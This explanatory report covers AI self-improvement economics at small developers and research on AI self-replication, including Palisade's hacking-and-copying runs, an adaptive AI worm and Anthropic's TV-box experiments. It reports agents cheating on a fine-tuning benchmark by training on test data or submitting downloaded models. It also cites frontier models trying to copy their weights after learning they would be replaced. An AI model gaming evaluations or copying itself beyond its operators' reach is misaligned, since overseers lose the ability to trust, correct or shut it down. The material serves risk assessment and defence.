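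A small developer could use its AI to improve itself in several ways. It could fine-tune an open-weight model to be better at research, then have that model do the next round of improvement. It could have the agent rewrite its own instructions and tools without changing the weights. Or it could find a way to run the model more cheaply. If the same money pays for twice as many copies, the developer has twice as many researchers, even though none is more capable.

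All of these need a reliable way to tell an improvement from a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best when a strict check is available, such as a computer-checked proof or a program that either runs or fails, and worst when a model judges its own output. Without outside feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. Autoresearch avoids this problem by using a single number that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, but no such number exists for whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

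Agents can do research cheaply when results can be clearly scored. Anthropic gave nine agents an AI safety problem in which a strong model is trained using only a weaker model's labels. The goal was to close as much as possible of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what the strong model would achieve with correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days for about $18,000, which a well-funded start-up could easily pay.

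### Agents that fine-tune other models

PostTrainBench measures a skill that a small developer's AI would need to improve itself. It gives an agent ten hours on one H100 to improve a small base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little training in following instructions. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent chooses its own data and methods, with no starter code and no human help. The final score is an average over seven tests and four base models with 1 to 4 billion weights each.

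The best agent in the results that Clark cited scored 28%. The open-weight GLM-5.2 has since scored 34.3%, according to BestHub's *How GLM-5.2 Surpassed Claude Fable 5 to Top Design Arena Rankings*, so small developers can now download an agent that beats those results.

How impressive this is depends on how well the base models score before any training. *To Train or To Game*, by thinkingaides, gives a score of 18.1% for prompting alone. By that measure, GLM-5.2 closed about half of the gap between the untrained models and the companies' own versions, which score 51%. Maxim AI's *PostTrainBench* gives a starting score of 7.5%, which would mean that GLM-5.2 closed about three-fifths of the gap.

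AI agents can already beat AI companies at tuning models for narrow tasks. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. A small developer may accept its system getting worse at poetry and medicine if it gets better at research.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. The researchers checked for this and could discount those runs, but a nine-person firm that automatically promotes the highest-scoring version might use one that cheated to run the next round.

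PostTrainBench does not yet show self-improvement, because the agents are much larger than the models they train. For that, GLM-5.2 would have to train a copy of itself or a model of similar size. Fully training a model with 500 billion weights, at 16 bytes of memory per weight, takes 8 terabytes, or a hundred H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Ten hours on those GPUs would cost about $2,000. A start-up with $100,000 a month could afford fifty such attempts a month, while a hobbyist with $100 could afford half an hour on the same GPUs. Training only a small set of added weights would be much cheaper.

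The start-up's main obstacle is probably less money than the fact that Zhipu's engineers have already tuned GLM-5.2. On PostTrainBench, agents start from raw models and finish well below the level that professional staff reach. An agent trying to improve its own professionally tuned model would therefore start at about the level the best agents fail to reach. On current evidence, it could get better at something narrow but would struggle to improve overall.

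### How much of the work Anthropic has handed over

Frontier developers are much further along. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development led by AI rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This figure is based on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The 26% was at AL4, where, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction.

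So the figure does not mean that Claude ran a quarter of Anthropic's research alone. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, from internal records such as Slack messages, and the index is a prototype. Even so, the rise is far too large for loose definitions to explain.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A start-up with $100,000 a month could run nearly a tenth as many copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro continuously. But those copies would be much less capable than Anthropic's agents, and running them would take the whole budget, with no money left for experiments.

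The start-up would also lack supervision like Anthropic's. Anthropic checks each action before its agents take it. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A small developer whose agents misbehaved at the same rate would have fewer incidents, but might not notice any of them.

Automating research work speeds up progress by less than it raises researchers' productivity, because research also needs compute. A researcher at METR (2026) guessed in July that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5 times. Anthropic's own estimate implied a figure closer to 40 times, which Redwood's author thought was far too high.

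METR later estimated that AI capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for smaller developers.

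### When improvement speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a simple model of whether such gains build on themselves. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute. Let L be the amount of research labour, human or artificial. Then:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and if λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time the software doubles in quality, the same researchers make progress half as fast.

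Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that L grows in proportion to A. When A doubles, L doubles too, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If λ = 1 and r = 1.5, then β is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and each doubling takes 2^(0.67 − 1), or about 0.79, times as long as the one before. If r = 0.7 instead, β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes 2^(1.43 − 1), or about 1.35, times as long. The table shows ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, assuming the first takes 4.5 months. The bottom row uses the same β as the top row but keeps the amount of labour fixed.

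| | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth, relative to the first | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, r = 1.5 | 0.79 | 1/8 | 20 months |
| Closed loop, r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 45 months |
| Closed loop, r = 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 | 20 years |
| Labour fixed, β = 0.67 | 1.59 | 64 | 64 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in the top and bottom rows, so the difference between 20 months and 64 years comes entirely from whether better software adds to the research workforce. Autoresearch belongs in the bottom row. Its agents can keep improving a small model, but more and more slowly unless someone supplies more or better agents.

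The assumption that L grows in proportion to A is easiest to defend when the software improves by needing less computing power, since the same machines can then run proportionally more AI researchers. It is harder to defend when the software becomes more capable because, as Chan and colleagues point out, one genius may be impossible to replace with any number of mediocre researchers. If so, more capable software would add more to the workforce than the assumption implies.

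### What the estimates of r are worth

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held after full automation, with no other bottleneck, progress would accelerate. But the 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies wholly above 1, so the data for the other two areas are compatible with progress that fades.

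The biggest problem with these estimates is that developers gained researchers and chips at the same time over the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress attributed to research labour may have come from the chips. If so, r would be lower for a small developer on a fixed budget, whose compute isn't growing.

The average values behind the 17-month calculation described earlier are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This would be strange, because researchers in a larger field get in one another's way and repeat one another's work. But it would be expected if the extra researchers had arrived together with extra chips.

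Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research labour from the number of people who had published papers in each area. They could have missed researchers in neighbouring fields by drawing an area's boundary too narrowly, or counted people who contributed nothing by drawing it too widely. Either mistake could bias r upward or downward if the number of researchers grew at different rates inside and outside the boundary. They measured progress by how efficiently developers train models, even though the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how much those models cost to run.

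Other omissions suggest that r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools around a model, the areas a small developer can most easily work on.

For the field as a whole, r seems more likely to be above 1 than below it, though this is uncertain. Even r = 1.5 could not last. In the model, each doubling would be shorter than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into about 22 months. That is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point.

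### Compute for experiments

Researchers without chips cannot run experiments to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. A good researcher can sometimes learn from a small experiment what a careless researcher would need a large one to learn, or can find an error by reading the code. But some questions can be settled only by training a large model.

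Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate whether research labour can substitute for compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, labour substitutes for compute easily, so a growing workforce could keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. In the other, useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, so labour and compute are needed together, and adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing. Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be impossible if the second model holds, and that nobody yet knows which model is right.

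More efficient software does not by itself solve a small developer's shortage of compute for experiments. Suppose the developer discovers how to train any model with half the compute. Each old experiment now takes half as much compute. But the largest model the developer can train has also doubled in effective size, and if experiments have to grow in proportion, they take as much compute as before.

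A hobbyist who only wants a better small model can test each idea at full size in five minutes. Improving the large model that does the research is harder, because findings from small models may not carry over to it. Karpathy's 20 changes did carry over to a model with twice the depth, but the best open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than that.

Some of the most important ideas would show little benefit in small experiments. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute than when they train with little. Ten thousand agents running five-minute experiments might try such an idea, see hardly any benefit and discard it.

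### Work that cannot run in parallel

Extra researchers also help less when each step depends on the last. If a project consists of ten experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the previous one, a thousand agents will finish it no sooner than one agent. Even if only a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, unlimited labour can make it at most ten times as fast.

The growth equation ignores how long each experiment takes. With λ = 1, a million times the labour makes progress a million times as fast. Economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues cite Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* for the warning that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

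This limit is much worse for a frontier company than for a start-up. A company with the equivalent of millions of researchers could easily run out of useful things for them to do in parallel, especially during a training run that lasts for months, but a start-up with forty agents probably would not. The start-up's experiments are also shorter, so it could get through many rounds of improvement while a frontier company waits for one large model to finish training, though each round would change much less.

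The improvements that autoresearch found are unusually well suited to parallel work. Because the gains added up, separate agents could have found them independently and combined them afterwards. Larger discoveries often depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could have worked on fine-tuning chatbots until someone had trained a language model good enough to be worth fine-tuning.

### One small developer

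A start-up with $100,000 a month could spend half of it on running copies of GLM-5.2 and half on renting chips for experiments. It could then keep 36 copies running and rent 25,000 chip-hours, enough for roughly one H100 per copy.

Even if r is 1.5, this start-up will not have an intelligence explosion of its own, because its progress would start too slowly for the acceleration to matter. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but its initial pace depends on the amount of labour. The whole field currently doubles the efficiency of AI training software about every 4.5 months. If the start-up has a thousandth of that labour and λ is 1, its first doubling would take 375 years. If λ is 0.5, meaning that large workforces waste much of their effort, the first doubling would take about twelve years.

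This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because it assumes the start-up begins with the world's best software and tries to improve on it. The customs firm's agent had a much easier task, since nobody had ever tuned a model for the firm's forms. But quick gains of that kind would not make the agent better at research.

A small developer can also improve its AI by copying methods that others discover. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time in 2024, and that fifteen months later they had nearly solved the benchmark. An agent that can get a method working within a day of reading the paper gives its owner much of what the rest of the field discovers, as long as the field publishes it.

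Most small developers would gain more by waiting for the next open-weight model than by having their AI improve itself. Suppose a start-up's agents make its training software 11% more efficient. The field makes that much progress in about three weeks. When the next open-weight model comes out, the start-up can download it and get months of progress at once. It would lose any changes to the old model's weights, but could keep its data, its tools and its agents' notes on what worked.

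A closed self-improvement loop at a single small developer would therefore matter most if new open-weight models stopped appearing, because the developer could then use it to slowly surpass the last one released.

### Many developers who repeat the same work

A thousand such start-ups would have a thousand times the labour of one, but if none of them shares its results, each progresses no faster than it would alone. They would also duplicate most of each other's work. Suppose there are 1,000 promising changes to test, about as many as autoresearch@home's agents had proposed but not tried, according to BestHub. If 1,000 developers each test 100 of these changes, chosen at random, they run 100,000 experiments and together test practically every change. But about 99% of the experiments repeat one that another developer has already done, and each developer learns the results of only a tenth of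 the changes.

Real developers would probably do worse than this, because many of them rely on the same few base models and would try the same obvious changes first.

One exception is that if a thousand developers work separately, the luckiest may do much better than the average, and its system can improve without the others sharing anything. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a method that lets its AI keep improving itself, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. Such repeated effort adds little to steady progress, but it is a fairly good way to find a rare method if the developers are not all making the same mistake.

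### Many developers who share results

If the same thousand start-ups shared everything, their combined labour would, by the arithmetic above, equal that of the whole field today, and they could in principle double the efficiency of their software in 4.5 months. If they also used each improvement to run more or better researchers, whether their progress then accelerated would depend on r.

Sharing results and criticism helps agents on a small scale. Given the same number of experiments, a team of agents that pooled their results and criticised one another's proposals reached a target score in training a small language model 1.9 times as fast as autoresearch's single agent. When both started from an already highly tuned version, the team found seven further improvements and the single agent found none.

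Sharing results among strangers is harder. Autoresearch's scores can't be compared across different hardware, so somebody has to repeat a result before relying on it. Some apparent improvements are also just luck. If 1% of useless changes happen to score well, 2,300 experiments will produce up to 23 false discoveries, and a system that sends every new best result to everyone will spread them. Checking results takes compute, and dishonest entries in the shared log add to the amount needed.

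The larger difficulty is that compute for experiments is harder to pool than labour. A thousand start-ups with 35 chips each have 35,000 chips in total, enough for a large training run, but the chips are in a thousand different places. If small experiments are informative, the start-ups could still do about as well as one company with the same resources. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, the start-ups would need decentralised training, which has so far produced far smaller models than the frontier companies have.

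Replication could sustain progress that would otherwise fade, because copies that spread to new machines add labour even if the software doesn't improve. If r is only 0.7, a closed loop on a fixed set of machines would fade, but progress need not fade if the number of machines keeps growing and the copies share what they learn. In the growth equation, the software eventually improves at r/(1 − r) times the rate at which the machines multiply. With r = 0.7 this is about 2.3 times, so if the machines doubled every year, the software would eventually double about every five months. Reaching that pace from a small start would take a long time, and the growth would last only as long as the copies could keep finding new machines. Even so, an estimate of r below 1 is less reassuring for a spreading population than for a company with a fixed data centre.

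Even a large, well-organised community would find it hard to overtake the frontier companies, because the companies can read whatever it publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic would have the community's discoveries as well as their own, and far more compute to use them with. The community could keep its results secret only by restricting who may join, which would reduce the labour available to it.

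## Whether AI systems can copy themselves beyond their operators' reach

Copies of an AI system can add to a population's research labour only if they can get onto new machines, run there and stay. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves in this way, mostly in environments they built for the purpose. They know a good deal about whether a system can install a working copy, but much less about whether it could pay for one or keep it running while people tried to remove it.

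### The abilities that replication needs

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, getting a copy to run on a new machine, and keeping it running there for a long time. Its test, RepliBench, measures them separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating, though they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving fast. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but bad at setting up copies on those computers and keeping their access afterwards.

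Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but RepliBench counted a task as solved if any one of ten attempts worked. Under that rule, an agent with a 7% chance on each attempt would pass about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%). The rule is reasonable for an agent that can keep retrying, but it greatly overstates the chance of success for one that gets a single attempt before somebody notices. The UK AI Security Institute also cautioned that an agent could pass every component task and still fail to combine them.

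Obtaining weights is a problem mainly for closed models. Open weights are public, and an agent that copies only its instructions does not need weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an Alignment Forum essay about such agents, compares their potential harm to that of computer viruses and describes an existential threat as unlikely.

### Copying on request

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first well-known experiments on complete self-replication, using two open-weight models. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in nine of ten. In one version, the system had to detect a coming shutdown and copy itself first. In another, it had to instruct its copy to make a further copy. When files were missing or another program interfered, the systems fixed the problem or restarted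 the machine.

The Fudan group followed this in March 2025 with a study of 32 AI systems, 11 of which could copy themselves. One of the 11 ran on Qwen2.5-32B and succeeded 70% of the time. Compressed to half a byte per weight, that model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming graphics card, so hobbyists could already run a system with this ability.

However, the researchers had given the agents direct access to the machine that received the copy, and had told them to replicate. BGR raised the second objection at the time, saying it should surprise nobody that an AI can do what people tell it to do. The Fudan results are good evidence that a model can install itself, but little evidence of whether it could get onto someone else's machine or would try.

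### Breaking in and copying together

Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into another computer to copy themselves, a step missing from earlier tests. In each run described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent received one prompt and then, without help, had to gain control of a second computer, install a language model there along with the program that runs the agent, and get the new copy to respond. Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments, with 22 wordings of the task.

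Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18% for the older model and from about 65% to 90% for the newer one, but these ranges are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Palisade's percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column below counts refusals as failures.

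| Model | What it copied | Refused | Success when it tried | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A Qwen model | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A Qwen model | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 4 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | A Qwen model | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
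| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves in the strict sense. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, the copy it left behind was Qwen3.5-122B, which is much worse at the task. A chain of copies started by Opus would therefore succeed at its first jump 81% of the time and at the next jump at Qwen's rate. The 81% is better read as an indication of what open-weight models may achieve once they catch up, which is how Palisade uses it.

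Refusals helped a good deal with some models but are a weak protection overall. Another open-weight model in the experiments, Qwen3.6-35B, never refused in its 31 runs, and anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing.

Breaking into the target was often easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it attempted, but the helper agent it started found the model files to copy in only 26%. An earlier 35-billion-weight Qwen model gained control in 36% of runs and never completed a copy, while its successor of the same size completed one in 13%. Newer models tend to make fewer mundane mistakes, such as losing track of a file.

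Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The machines had different flaws, so the later ones may have been harder. With one attempt at each machine, a chain would reach the third about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). Palisade therefore saved the successful copies and started many new runs from each.

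Researchers then ran a chain without saved copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented server in Canada, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from there to India. They stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. If the model's 33% success rate held on each machine, a chain of three would succeed only about 4% of the time, so this run shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't establish how often one would succeed.

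### The objections to Palisade's results

The researchers had planted one easy flaw in each target, and the targets had no defences. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly made this objection in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* and added that malware has been copying itself for decades. O'Reilly still thought this was probably the first time a model had exploited flaws to copy itself to a new server. The objection about planted flaws now applies less to frontier models, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident broke into a real company that nobody had weakened for them. It still mostly applies to small open-weight models, which can most easily copy their own weights to another machine.

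Palisade's agents were also following instructions. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes that the experiment tests the ability to replicate, not the propensity to do so. Palisade agrees that propensity is a separate question. The distinction hardly matters when someone releases a replicating agent on purpose, because that person will supply the instruction. It matters a lot for systems that act on their own initiative, for which there is less evidence. Palisade cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

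Another objection is that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic, as experts told Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Palisade replies that the trend matters more than today's limits. The difficulty also depends on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs 33 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, while Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes and needs 72 minutes. A 9-billion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight needs six minutes. The objection is therefore very strong for a stolen frontier model but fairly weak for a small one, and success rates for small models are rising.

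In some runs, the agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. A replicator that did this would not have to send the weights, but it would depend on a website whose owner can watch for unusual download patterns and block them.

While these scores were rising, two frontier developers gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped that trigger by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Other evaluators still assess it. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists self-replication among the seven main risks it assesses.

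### A worm that supplies its own computing power

An ordinary worm such as WannaCry carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm, built at the University of Toronto, that generates a separate plan for each machine it encounters, so no single patch would stop it.

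The group tested the prototype on a mixed network of servers, workstations and household devices. Infected machines with a graphics processor ran an open-weight model small enough for one such chip. Weaker machines sent their queries to these, as a diagram from the group's lab, CleverHans, illustrates. Once the worm is running, its maker therefore does not have to pay for computing, and no AI company can cut the worm off by closing an account. But if defenders cleared the few machines with graphics processors, the rest would have no model to query until the worm infected another such machine.

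Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, puts the prototype's success rate for a full attack at about 37%. A worm can usually try more than once, and three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 75% of the time. Clark expects an internet full of attacking and defending agents, in which people may have to release defensive agents of their own to act like white blood cells.

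David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, described it to Scientific American as a "wake-up call" for people who develop countermeasures. The group withheld the name of its model and some operational details to prevent misuse. This was surely right, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check than Palisade's, whose code is public.

### Anthropic's television boxes

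Palisade's servers had data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the Toronto worm needed at least some machines with a good graphics processor. Such machines are fairly scarce, and their owners are likely to notice if someone else uses them. Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator could spread without such machines. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, lists the five steps required: find a device, gain the right to run programs on it, transfer the weights, start the model, and repeat from there. The study covered these steps in three experiments, and no small model completed all of them.

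Researchers tested whether cheap hardware can run a useful model. They bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes at about $55 each, or $825 in total. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, so they split it across all 15. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly two pages of text an hour.

Another experiment tested whether a small model can adapt to unfamiliar machines. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, and it did better when given notes from earlier attempts. The types that Tom's Hardware lists range from a small hobbyist board through Apple computers to AMD's data-centre chips. Most are far more powerful than a television box, so the result is evidence that the model can adapt to different hardware, but not that it can run on cheap devices.

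In the third experiment, Anthropic tested whether models could spread to eight simulated Android devices it had set up in Google's cloud with no login required. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they did not use this option well.

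With only five trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%. More importantly, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on each simulated device. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, too many for the devices to hold, so it ran on a separate server throughout. Llama 3.1 8B could not have carried on the work, so the spread would have stopped if Anthropic had switched off that one server.

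Michael Bailey, a worm researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that the study's self-replication framing was "somewhat of a misnomer." His example was sharding, which means splitting one model across several machines. An ordinary worm puts a complete copy of itself on every device it infects, while each television box in Anthropic's experiment held only a fragment that does nothing on its own. Sharding by itself seems a weak reason to reject the term, since fifteen boxes that set up another fifteen would have reproduced as a group. A much better reason is that GLM-5.2 installed a different model.

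Bailey also questioned how new the threat is. Mirai, the 2016 botnet that helped knock Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users, already ran on routers and cameras with different kinds of chips, but a person had to adapt it to each kind. AI might take over that work, which would change "the economics between attackers and defenders". Bailey did not think Anthropic had demonstrated this convincingly, however, because the break-in was trivial.

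Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they describe the results on open devices as an upper bound and state, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their argument is about where the technology is heading. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, they compare AI worms with coding agents in 2024, which then showed only "signs of life".

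Saxton tried a home version of the problem using the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, which fits on a household computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, about as much as the best of Anthropic's boxes. Given three rules and a list of three devices it could control, the model followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with one old model is weak evidence, but it gives a fair idea of the gap between models that fit on such devices and models that could carry out a break-in.

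### Which piece is missing

Anthropic found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to carry them out in sequence. Yet in Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under that limit, had already completed the whole sequence in a third of its attempts. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different machines. A server with a large graphics processor runs standard software and can hold the entire model, while a television box can do neither without a lot of improvisation.

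So a small model can already replicate across well-equipped servers that have easy flaws, though not yet across household devices.

The household version would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that, at the speeds it measured on the boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new installation and Gemma 4 would need 71 to 150. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma's range is about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of output. A data-centre chip producing 50 tokens a second would generate the lower figure in 33 minutes, so the delay is due much more to the hardware than to the amount of output required.

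A replicator might also spread faster by using its model less. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which ordinary code handles routine work and the model runs only when something unexpected happens. The malware would lose little adaptability, and the time per device could fall from days to hours. Estimates of how fast such a system would spread should therefore leave a wide margin for faster spread.

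### Forecasts

Anthropic extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index to forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. A small model could reach the required index score and still fail at replication, because the index is built from benchmark scores and developers tune small models heavily for public benchmarks. The only convincing check is to run the model through the same eight-device test.

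Palisade's figures are another reason not to rely on a smooth trend. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its attempts, while GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of its own. The success rate on a task with many consecutive steps can stay near zero for a long time while each step becomes more reliable, and then rise quickly. If a task has ten steps, raising the reliability of each from 70% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from about 3% to 60%. Anthropic's date could therefore be too early or too late.

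Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, told Engadget that the summer of 2027 had seemed a more likely time to become really worried, but added that Anthropic probably has better information. Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear and regards their consequences as a completely open question. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). These people disagree less than it might appear, since Martin denied that there is a crisis now and Canal's date is only about half a year after Anthropic's.

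GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts to forecast the damage from worms in 2026, with and without wide access to AI that can help build them. Wide access roughly tripled the median estimated chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more. It also raised median expected damage for the year two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which policies on releases and safeguards would help. The estimates cover any worm that AI helps to build, including those that contain no model, so they reflect the risk from malicious users more than from runaway systems.

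### How fast defenders would have to remove copies

Anthropic expects a household replicator to have a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubles every T days, it is multiplied by 2^(1/T) each day. Suppose defenders remove a share f of the copies every day. The population stays level when

2^(1/T) × (1 − f) = 1, which gives f = 1 − 2^(−1/T)

A population of copies that doubles every three days grows by 26% a day, and defenders have to remove about 21% of the copies daily to stop it growing.

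| Doubling time | Share of copies to remove each day |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 75% |
| 1 day | 50% |
| 3 days | 21% |
| 7 days | 9% |
| 14 days | 5% |

If the copies double every three days, removing about 21% of them each day holds the population steady, and results differ a great deal near that threshold. With 15% removed each day, the population still doubles every ten days. With 25% removed, it halves every twelve days, and 10,000 copies would fall to one in a little over five months. With 30% removed, that would take about ten weeks.

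A high average removal rate can hide a group of machines where copies are still multiplying. Suppose 90% of the copies are on company machines, where staff find half of them every day, and 10% are on television boxes, where owners find 2% a day. Defenders are then removing 45% of all copies a day, more than twice what the formula requires. But if the copies on television boxes spread mainly to other television boxes, their number still doubles every 3.3 days. Within a few weeks, nearly all the surviving copies are on television boxes and the overall removal rate has fallen towards 2%. Defenders therefore have to reach the threshold in the worst-guarded group of machines, however many copies they remove elsewhere.

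A population of copies grows whenever the average copy produces more than one further copy before somebody removes it, so it can grow even if most attempts fail. At a success rate of 6%, the lowest that Palisade measured in its chains, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce one further copy. If each attempt takes 54 minutes, the average for a jump in Palisade's chain from Canada to India, those attempts take about 15 hours. Low success rates help defenders most if they treat every failed attempt as an alarm.

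### Why growth levels off

No population can keep doubling, because it runs out of suitable machines. Slammer shows how soon this can happen. It initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, a pace that would have infected about 10²¹ computers in ten minutes. It actually infected about 75,000, because the network links filled up and most of the vulnerable machines already had it. Similarly, if every copy in Palisade's chain made another every 54 minutes, a single copy would become more than 100 million within a day, far more than the number of servers that could hold them.

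A standard way to describe this is

growth in N per day = g × N × (1 − N/K) − m × N

where N is the number of copies, K is the number that all the suitable machines could hold, g is the growth rate when copies are rare, and m is the rate at which defenders remove them. The term in brackets is the share of suitable machines that are still free. When half of them are taken, half of the attempts hit a machine that already has a copy, and growth from new copies falls by half.

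Removing copies too slowly to end an outbreak still makes it smaller. The population settles where growth is zero, at N = K × (1 − m/g). A three-day doubling time means g = 0.23 per day. If copies survive for 20 days on average, m is 0.05 per day and the population levels off at 78% of K. If they survive for a week on average, it levels off at 38%.

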